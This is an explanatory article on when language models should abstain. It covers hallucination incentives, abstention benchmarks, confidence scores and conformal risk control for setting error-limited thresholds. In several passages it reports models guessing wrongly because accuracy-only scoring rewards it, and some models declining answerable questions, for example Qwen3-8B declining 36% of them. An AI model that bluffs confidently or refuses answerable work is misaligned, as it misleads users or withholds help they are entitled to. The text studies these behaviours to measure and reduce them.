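# Deciding when a language model should abstain: agreement between models and conformal error guarantees

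## Abstention and how it is scored

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. It will reply fluently to almost any question, even if it never learned the answer. Abstention means declining to answer. The model writes "I don't know", or the system around it passes the question to a person. Abstention is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it is difficult because a language model's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones.

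In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These replies are hallucinations, which OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, defines as plausible but false statements. They result from a knowledge gap, which means that the model lacks or misremembers the fact.

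A model should also abstain when a question leaves out information it needs, because more knowledge would not help it answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Abstention benchmarks often mix such questions with ones the model lacks the knowledge to answer, which matters when interpreting their results.

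### Why models guess

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can pick up from other examples. Birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task: telling valid statements from errors, on a test that mixes the two half and half. The model itself can serve as the classifier, if one labels "valid" every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

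$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements the model misclassifies and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because each right date has 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will often write false ones. A version of the argument for facts that follow no pattern implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

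The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never err, but its $\delta$ would be large. Later training could in principle make models abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

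Their follow-up paper put a price on this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 short factual questions. In a second condition each model produced two independent answers, compared them, and abstained if they were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5 the double-check cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have marked down every one of them for a large drop in errors. (Whether developers have actually turned down such fixes for that reason is a separate matter, which the experiment doesn't address.)

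The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has expected score $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

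### How well current models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions like the one about the dog's prescription. Larger Llama models were barely better at abstaining than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, but that figure comes from comparing only two reasoning models with the versions they were built from. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

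Newer results are more mixed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions, so it measures knowledge gaps fairly directly. On the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. Its overall error rate is low, but on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

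Artificial Analysis also publishes that last quantity, wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest share, at 4%. A low share can be misleading, since a model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. Small models can decline too often or too rarely. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the questions it should have answered, while Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of those it should have declined.

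As of mid-2026, models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions, had more trouble deciding when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair calling for action and the other for abstention. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5% on the paired score. On average, the models were 21 percentage points more accurate at acting than at abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7% of the tasks that called for action and 43.6% of those that called for abstention.

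### Confidence scores from a single model

A system can abstain more selectively by computing a confidence score instead of relying on the model's own "I don't know". A confidence score is any number that ranks answers from least to most likely to be correct, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. Six such scores, each needing only one model, recur in the experiments.

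Token probability takes the least computation. The model assigns a probability to every token as it writes, and multiplying or averaging these over the answer gives a score. The score depends on the wording as well as the fact, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can score low. For stated confidence, the model is asked after it answers for the probability that the answer is correct, and the number in its reply is the score. This method doesn't use the token probabilities. In a related method, usually written P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

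Self-consistency uses repetition. The model answers the same question $K$ times with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{K},$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ counts the samples that give the majority answer. If 41 of 50 samples agree, $C$ is 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays give 1/3, the lowest value three samples allow. On a four-option multiple-choice question $C$ cannot fall below about 1/4 even if the model picks at random, so the same value means different things on different tests.

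Measuring agreement between free-text answers requires deciding which ones match. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, groups sampled answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The entropy of the groups is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of probability in group $i$. It is 0 if every sample means the same thing and $\log 2$, about 0.69, if the probability is split evenly between two meanings. High entropy indicates doubt, so its negative can serve as a confidence score.

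A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer will be right. Training the probe requires questions with known answers, and running it requires access to the activations, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only through an interface.

### Four outcomes, several ways to count them

Once a system can decline, each question has one of four outcomes. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, label them A to D. To fill in the bottom row, an evaluator makes the model answer every question anyway and then checks what the declined answers would have been. Take 100 questions:

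| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | A = 60 | C = 10 |
| Declined | B = 10 | D = 20 |

The model answers 70 of 100 questions, an answer rate of 70%, and gets 10 of those answers wrong. The overall error rate is 10 out of all 100 questions, or 10%. The error rate among answers is 10 out of 70, or 14.3%, which is the rate experienced by users who see only the answers.

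Feng and colleagues use four further measures, which include reliable accuracy, effective reliability and abstain accuracy. Reliable accuracy, $A/(A+C)$, is the share of given answers that are right, or one minus the error rate among answers. Effective reliability, $(A-C)/(A+B+C+D)$, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions, which is the same as a score with a penalty of 1. Abstain accuracy, $(A+D)/(A+B+C+D)$, is the share of questions that the system either answers correctly or declines when it would have been wrong.

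Abstain F1 measures only how well the system catches the model's wrong answers. Its precision is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, $D/(B+D)$, and its recall is the share of the model's wrong answers that the system withheld, $D/(C+D)$. Both are 20/30, or 0.667, here, so their harmonic mean, F1, is also 0.667.

It is useful to compare this system with two crude ones that use the same model, one that answers all 100 questions and one that declines them all.

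| Measure | Selective system | Answers everything | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Error rate among answers | 14.3% | 30% | undefined |
| Reliable accuracy | 0.857 | 0.70 | undefined |
| Effective reliability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Abstain accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Abstain F1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.462 |

The system that answers every question scores higher on plain accuracy, 70 to 60, which shows how this metric rewards guessing. The overall error rate rewards abstaining, because a system can reduce it to zero by answering nothing. Reliable accuracy has a milder form of this weakness, since a system that answers one very easy question and declines the other 99 can score 1.0. A low error rate therefore means little without the answer rate.

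The ranking also depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3, the selective system scores 30 points and the one that answers everything scores −20. With a penalty of 9, the selective system drops to −30, and declining everything would be the better policy.

### Judging a score before choosing a threshold

All of these measures describe a system whose threshold is already set. To judge the confidence score by itself, researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a model gives three right answers with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers with scores 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer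 scores higher in every pair except one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and it doesn't show where to set the threshold. The curve of error rate against answer rate is closer to what a user needs. It shows the error rate among the answers given as the system answers a growing share of questions, starting with the highest-scoring answers. With a good score, the error rate stays low until the answer rate is high. At an answer rate of 100%, every score gives the model's ordinary error rate.

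As the system answers more of the five questions above, the error rate among answers goes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5. It falls at the fourth answer because that answer is right. The overall error rate goes 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 and can never fall, because answering another question cannot remove a mistake. This makes the overall error rate much easier to guarantee than the error rate among answers.

A score can separate answerable from unanswerable questions well and still lead to many errors at a particular threshold. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten small open models just before each began its reply. They took the difference between the model's strongest preference for a token that opens an answer and its strongest preference for one that opens an "I don't know". This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of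 0.811, well above chance. Yet with the threshold at zero, where the two preferences are equal, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A stricter threshold would make the models abstain on more of these, but also on more questions they could have answered.

The usual way to pick a threshold is by trial and error. For their token-probability baseline, Feng and colleagues choose the cutoff that produces the fewest bad decisions on a set of held-out questions, which maximises abstain accuracy on that set. This cutoff may work well, but it comes with no guarantee for new questions.

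Cross-model disagreement provides a score for deciding when to abstain. If a second model's answers or probabilities conflict with the first model's answer, that answer is less trustworthy. Conformal calibration sets a threshold for this score, or any other, with a proven limit on the error rate. The limit can still hold if the score ranks answers badly, but the system then has to decline more questions.

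## Theory: choosing the abstention threshold with conformal calibration

A threshold chosen by trial and error tends to give a higher error rate on new questions than on the questions used to choose it, because it was selected for doing well on those questions. Suppose a developer wants an overall error rate of at most 5%, tries many thresholds on 100 questions with known answers, and keeps the lowest one at which the system gives no more than 5 wrong answers. If the questions are independent and no scores are tied, the error rate on new questions averages 6/101, or about 5.9%. Conformal calibration removes this bias, but it requires an assumption about the questions.

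### Exchangeability

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the calibration questions, each with its correct answer and whatever the model produced for it, and let $Z_{n+1}$ be a new question. Exchangeability means that for every permutation $\sigma$,

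$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The consequence is easier to picture. Put all $n+1$ cases in one pile and forget which was new. Each case in the pile is then equally likely to be the new one.

Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed bank. Exchangeable cases can depend on each other. In an example from the textbook, two variables take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Knowing one variable changes the odds for the other, but the two are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution the same.

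Exchangeability fails when new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. A threshold set on quiz trivia has no guarantee for questions about drug doses. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to an updated model, whose scores and mistakes may be different. Developers can also break exchangeability by using the calibration questions to build the score. A hidden-state probe trained on those questions would probably separate right from wrong answers better on them than on new questions, so developers need separate questions to train it.

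### Split conformal prediction

The "split" in split conformal prediction is this separation of training data from calibration data. The method belongs to a family that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. In its basic form, it returns a prediction set instead of abstaining. The set is a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

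In this example, a model gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. There are 99 calibration questions and the target is 90%, so the permitted error level $\alpha$ is 10%.

1. For each calibration question, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. This score runs the opposite way to a confidence score, since a high value means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
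2. Sort the scores and find the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here that is the 90th. Say it equals 0.85.
3. For a new question, list every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the prediction set contains the first two.

By exchangeability, the score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It lands in the lowest 90 places with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the correct option. (Ties can only help.) In general,

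$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has the same set coverage as a good one, but its lists are longer.

Prediction sets are less suitable for open questions, where there is no fixed list of options and the candidates usually come from the model's own samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that if the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of the calibration questions, no set drawn from them can reach 90% coverage. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the right answer may never appear. A list of answers can also be useless to whoever receives it. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates written instructions for robots into formal logic, and the planning software that receives the translation can execute only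 one formula, so it needs either a single answer or none.

### A loss for abstention

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from set coverage to other kinds of error. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold so that the expected loss on a new case stays at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. The loss can be any bounded quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to language models. Their system answers question $X$ if its confidence score $g(X)$ is at least $\lambda$, and declines otherwise. The loss is

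$$\ell(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(X) \ge \lambda \text{ and the answer is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Abstaining always has a loss of 0, even if the model's answer would have been right. The expected loss is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, which is the overall error rate.

Raising $\lambda$ can turn an answer into an abstention but cannot change what the answer says. The loss on a question can therefore drop from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises, and it can never go from 0 to 1. If the model gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.7, the loss is 1 at every threshold up to 0.7 and 0 at every threshold above it. If the answer is right, the loss is 0 throughout. (The error rate among answers can rise with the threshold, so it needs a different theory.)

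Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers that the system gives on the $n$ calibration questions at threshold $\lambda$. The rule is to choose the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha .$$

The lowest passing threshold is the best choice because it lets the system answer the most questions. Suppose the developer fixes a finite list of candidate thresholds in advance, so that "lowest" is unambiguous. The list includes a threshold so high that the system never answers, which the system uses if no other candidate passes.

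Split conformal prediction is a special case in which the loss is 1 when the set leaves out the right answer. With 99 questions and $\alpha$ at 10%, the rule permits 9 misses, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, as before.

### Why the rule works

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the developer's threshold, $\hat\lambda$, with another one that nobody could compute in practice.

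1. *Treat the new question as one more calibration case.* Imagine someone who knows the correct answer to the new question as well. This person picks the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most $\alpha(n+1)$ wrong answers on all $n+1$ questions. Call it $\lambda'$.
2. *Assume the worst loss on the new question.* The developer doesn't know whether the system would get the new question wrong, so the rule adds 1 to the count as if it would. The true count on all $n+1$ questions is either $W(\hat\lambda)$ or $W(\hat\lambda)+1$, so if $\hat\lambda$ passes the developer's test it also passes the other person's. Hence $\lambda'$ is no higher than $\hat\lambda$. Since the loss can only fall as the threshold rises, the loss on the new question at $\hat\lambda$ is no larger than at $\lambda'$.
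3. *Use symmetry.* The threshold $\lambda'$ depends on which $n+1$ questions are in the pile, but not on their order. At $\lambda'$, the system gets at most $\alpha(n+1)$ of them wrong. The new question is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the chance that it is one of those is at most $\alpha$.

The system therefore gives a wrong answer to the new question with probability at most $\alpha$. This limit also holds if no threshold passed, because the system then declines every question and its loss is 0.

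Only step 2 needs a loss that never rises. Without that property, the guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value under the rule is arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. First, a loss that never rises makes the rule stable, which roughly means that leaving a case out of the calibration doesn't increase the loss on that case. Second, stability implies the guarantee. Other losses could therefore have a guarantee too, if someone can prove stability another way.

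The rule also keeps the expected error rate from falling far below the limit. If the questions are independent, the scores have no ties and the model would exceed the limit if it answered every question, the expected error rate is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% limit, it is between 4.8% and 5%.

### How many wrong answers the rule allows

For a limit of 5%, the rule requires $W + 1 \le 0.05(n+1)$. With 1,000 calibration questions, the right-hand side is 50.05, so the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. With 100 questions it may give 4, and with 19 it may give none. With fewer than 19, $1/(n+1)$ is more than 5%, so the system must always abstain, even if it answers every calibration question correctly. This happened to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues when they calibrated with 10 or 15 questions. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 questions.

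The correction is therefore small when the calibration set is large. Requiring only a measured error rate of at most 5% would allow 50 wrong answers in 1,000, while the guarantee allows 49.

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so the system may do much worse on some subjects. If half the questions are about history and half about medicine, an overall error rate of 5% could mean 1% on history and 9% on medicine. Wang and colleagues address this by calibrating each group of inputs separately, which gives a limit for each group but leaves fewer calibration cases in each. Splitting 1,000 questions among 50 subjects leaves 20 per subject. With a 5% limit, each subject's threshold would then have to exclude every wrong answer among its 20 calibration questions.

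### A guarantee for one calibration set

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. If many developers each drew their own 1,000 questions, set a threshold and had the system answer one new question, on average at most 5% of them would get a wrong answer. But a real developer sets one threshold and uses it for thousands of questions. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually few of the model's confident mistakes, the threshold will be too low, and the error rate will stay above 5% for as long as the developer keeps that threshold.

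We can calculate how often this happens if the questions are independent and no scores are tied. Let $\lambda_0$ be the threshold at which the true overall error rate is exactly 5%. A developer chooses a threshold below $\lambda_0$ if the system gives 49 or fewer wrong answers on the calibration set at $\lambda_0$. The number of wrong answers at $\lambda_0$ follows a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials and probability 5%, so it is 49 or fewer about 48% of the time. Almost half the developers therefore have a true error rate above 5%. Most of these rates are only slightly above 5%, but about 8% of all developers have a rate above 6%. With 100 calibration questions, the spread is much wider, and about 9% of developers have a rate above 8%.

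For prediction sets, coverage varies with the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows a similar spread in practice. They set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that an image model fails to mark, calibrated on 1,000 images, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the 781 test images, which also changed with every split.

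A developer can ask for a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate is at most 5%. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) show how to get one in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. For each threshold, the developer uses the calibration set to compute an upper confidence bound, a number that falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which the bound is under 5% there and at every higher threshold.

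The proof uses the fact that the error rate only falls as the threshold rises, so the method can fail only by choosing a threshold below $\lambda_0$. This happens only if the bound at $\lambda_0$ is under 5% when the true error rate there is 5%, which has a probability of at most 5%. The bound therefore has to be reliable only at $\lambda_0$, even though the developer searched through many thresholds. The method requires questions drawn independently from a single distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

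How many wrong answers this allows depends on the bound. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the measured error rate $\hat R$:

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, here 5%. With 1,000 questions the margin is 3.87 percentage points. The measured rate must be below 1.13%, so the system may give only 11 wrong answers. Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the error rate, although counts of rare events vary much less than counts of common ones.

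Bates and colleagues recommend an exact binomial bound when the loss is either 0 or 1. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing 38 or fewer wrong answers in 1,000 would be about 4.3%, and the chance of seeing 39 or fewer would be about 6.0%, so the exact bound allows at most 38 wrong answers.

| Calibration questions | Average guarantee | 95% guarantee, exact binomial | 95% guarantee, Hoeffding |
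|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | always abstains | always abstains |
| 59 | 2 | 0 | always abstains |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | always abstains |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 11 |

*Wrong answers allowed on the calibration set for a 5% limit on the overall error rate.*

The exact bound needs at least 59 calibration questions before the system can answer anything, and Hoeffding's bound needs 600. With 1,000 questions, the difference between 49 and 38 is small, so a developer deploying a single system has little reason to settle for the average guarantee. The stronger guarantee is much more restrictive when there are only 100 questions.

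Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also derive a high-probability guarantee directly from the average one. With Markov's inequality alone, an average error rate of at most 5% implies only that the true error rate is below 50% with probability at least 90%. They improve on this by dividing the calibration set into parts, calibrating on each part and keeping the strictest threshold. With three parts, the error rate is at most $e$ (about 2.72) times the limit used in calibration, with 95% probability. Guaranteeing 5% this way would therefore require calibrating for about 1.8%. They left the method out of their experiments because it would make the system abstain too often.

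### Scoring answers by counting matches

The number of questions the system can answer within the error limit depends on the score. Suppose a model would get 30% of questions wrong if it answered them all, and the limit allows wrong answers on 5% of all questions. Wang and colleagues work out the answer rate at two extremes. A perfect score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the system can give all the right answers (70% of questions) and wrong answers to another 5%, for an answer rate of 75%. If the score is unrelated to correctness, about 30% of the answers given will be wrong at any threshold, so the system can answer only 0.05/0.30, or about 17%, of questions.

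Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a version of self-consistency that works for free text. The model, Google's Gemini Pro, first answers with randomness turned off, and this is the answer the user may see. It then answers 10 more times with randomness turned on. The match count is the number of these extra answers that agree with the first. To check whether an extra answer agrees, the researchers give the same model the question and both answers and ask it to rate the answers' similarity from 0 to 10. A rating above a cutoff counts as a match.

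In a more thorough version, the model compares every sample with every other, and the system gives the answer with the most matches. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. An alternative needs only one prompt, which shows the model its answer and a list of the 10 others and asks how many mean the same. The researchers average the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the number in the reply. If the model gives 70% to "8", 20% to "9" and 10% to "5", the expected match count is 7.9. This requires access to token probabilities, which not every company provides.

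The expected match count has the further advantage of producing few ties. With a plain match count there are only 11 possible scores, so the system has to answer or decline large groups of questions together. Here is an invented calibration set of 100 questions, 30 of which the model gets wrong:

| Match count | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total wrong at this threshold | (Total wrong + 1)/101 |
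|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7.9% |
| 0–6 | 5 | 23 | 30 | 30.7% |

For a 5% limit, the lowest threshold that passes is 8, where the exact value is 4.95%. At this threshold, the system answers 64 questions and gets 4 wrong. It can't answer only some of the questions with a match count of 7, because they all have the same score.

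Ties also restrict how low a developer can set the error limit. Wang and colleagues show that if the group with the best score contains $L_0$ wrong answers, no limit below $(L_0 + 1)/(n+1)$ is possible. In the invented example this minimum is 2/101, so with a 1% limit the system would always abstain. The wrong answers in that group are confident mistakes, which the model repeats every time it answers the question, so more samples won't expose them, although a second model might.

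Other researchers have since used the same loss and rule with related scores. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) computes its score from votes among sampled chains of reasoning. Wang and colleagues average a self-consistency score with a back-translation score. For the latter, a model translates the formal logic back into English, and another prompt compares the translation with the original instruction.

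### Deciding which answers are wrong

The rule counts wrong answers, but it isn't always obvious whether a free-text answer is wrong. People can't check thousands of answers by hand, so a program called a match function compares each answer with a reference answer and returns "same" if the two are equally correct and "different" otherwise. For example, if the question asks for any European capital, "London" matches "Paris".

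The match function can use the same similarity prompt as the match count, but mistakes in the two have different consequences. Poor similarity ratings in the match count make the score rank answers badly, so the system declines more questions, but the limit still holds. If the match function is poor, the limit applies to the rate of "different" verdicts instead of the rate of wrong answers.

A common method measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines the two in the same way as abstain F1. This works for short answers. On 100 hand-checked answers from the TriviaQA dataset, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found no mistakes with either F1 or recall, given suitable cutoffs.

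Long answers are harder to score by word overlap. Their other dataset, Temporal Sequences, contains puzzles such as working out when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given when people saw her elsewhere. The reference answer to that puzzle is "1pm to 4pm". The model's reply was correct but ran to more than 100 words, most of which aren't in the reference, so precision and F1 were low. Recall can be too high instead. A reply that went through the same sightings and wrongly concluded "10am to 1pm" would still contain all three words of the reference, so its recall would be perfect. On 100 hand-checked answers from this dataset, there were 45 mistakes with F1, 13 with recall, and 4 when the researchers instead prompted the model to rate similarity and required a rating of at least 7.

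Only one kind of mistake threatens the guarantee. If the match function returns "different" for a right answer, the developer counts too many errors and sets a stricter threshold than necessary. If it returns "same" for a wrong answer, the error goes uncounted. Every wrong answer either receives the verdict "different" or is a false match of this second kind, so

$$\text{wrong answers} \le \text{"different" verdicts} + \text{false matches}.$$

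Raising the similarity cutoff can turn "same" into "different" but never the reverse, so the number of false matches can only fall. This means that the conformal rule can set the cutoff as well. The loss is 1 if the match function returns "same" and a person judges that the answers differ, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the lowest cutoff for which (false matches + 1)/(n + 1) is within a chosen allowance. (The formula displayed in the paper adds up "different" verdicts instead. These become more common as the cutoff rises, so the formula doesn't fit the paper's own definition.)

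Even if all 4 mistakes on the long answers were false matches, the rule gives 5/101, so on average the true error rate should be at most about 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. For the short answers, which had no mistakes, the allowance is 1/101, or about 1 point. The allowance is added to the system's error limit, so if a developer calibrates the abstention threshold for 5% and the match function has an allowance of 5 points, the true error rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%, on average.

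Strictly, the theorem also requires the developer to fix the similarity score and the allowance before looking at the hand-checked answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turned to the prompted model after seeing word overlap fail, apparently on the same 100 answers. This probably made little difference, because the gap between 4 mistakes and 13 is large, but a fresh sample would show whether it did.

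*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) proposes setting the abstention threshold and the match cutoff together on one calibration set. The loss is 1 if the system answers and the match function returns "different". This loss can be reduced by abstaining more often or by making the match function more lenient. A match function that accepted everything would bring the loss to zero without any abstentions, but the system would still give the same wrong answers. The loss doesn't use human verdicts, so joint tuning can't replace the hand-checked answers. The proof also assumes that the loss never rises with a weighted sum of the two settings, which can fail when one setting goes up while the other comes down.

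## Theory: error rates among the answers actually given

A 5% limit on the overall error rate sounds like a promise that 19 of every 20 answers are right. It promises less, because the denominator includes the questions that the system declined. If $\alpha$ is the limit and $r$ is the answer rate, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered and wrong})}{P(\text{answered})} \le \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

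If wrong answers are limited to 5% of all questions, a system that answers 40% of the questions may be wrong on 12.5% of its answers, and one that answers 20% may be wrong on 25%. If a system answers only 5% of the questions, all of its answers could be wrong.

Users should expect rates close to these, because conformal risk control uses nearly all of the error it is allowed. In the earlier example of a model that gets 30% of questions wrong, a score unrelated to correctness let the system answer about 17% of questions. It would still get 30% of those answers wrong, so abstaining would not have made its answers more reliable. With a perfect score, the system would answer 75% of questions and get 6.7% of those answers wrong.

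*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* objects that the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits the error rate over all questions, while users, who can see whether the system answered, need to know how likely a given answer is to be right. Tightening the overall limit is an awkward fix because it also raises the threshold, which can lower the answer rate. At an answer rate of 40%, an overall limit of 2% would keep the error rate among answers to 5%. If the tighter limit reduces the answer rate to 30%, the error rate among answers can be 6.7%.

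### Why the earlier proof fails

A limit of $\alpha$ on the error rate among answers can be written as a condition on an expected loss. A wrong answer has a loss of $1-\alpha$, a right answer has a loss of $-\alpha$, and an abstention has a loss of zero. The error rate among answers is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the expected loss is zero or less. With a 5% limit, a wrong answer adds 0.95 to the total loss and a right one subtracts 0.05, so it takes 19 right answers to offset one wrong answer.

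This loss can rise as the threshold rises, because a right answer that becomes an abstention loses its credit. The proof for the overall error rate required a loss that never rises with the threshold, and without that property, the lowest passing threshold may have passed by luck. In the earlier five-question example, the error rate among answers was 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 as the number of answers went from one to five. With a limit of 30%, the system may give two answers or four, but not three.

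Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact counterexample to one such rule, which picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers plus one is at most $\alpha$ times the number of answers. The rule also fails in a simple invented case where the model is wrong on 10% of questions, the score is unrelated to correctness, and there are 20 calibration questions and a 5% limit. The system may answer only if the model gets all 20 right, which happens about 12% of the time. When it does, the system answers almost every new question and gets 10% of them wrong, twice the limit.

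The overall error rate in this case is only about 1.2%, because most calibration sets lead the system to abstain, and those abstentions lower the average. They don't lower the error rate among the answers given, which excludes declined questions.

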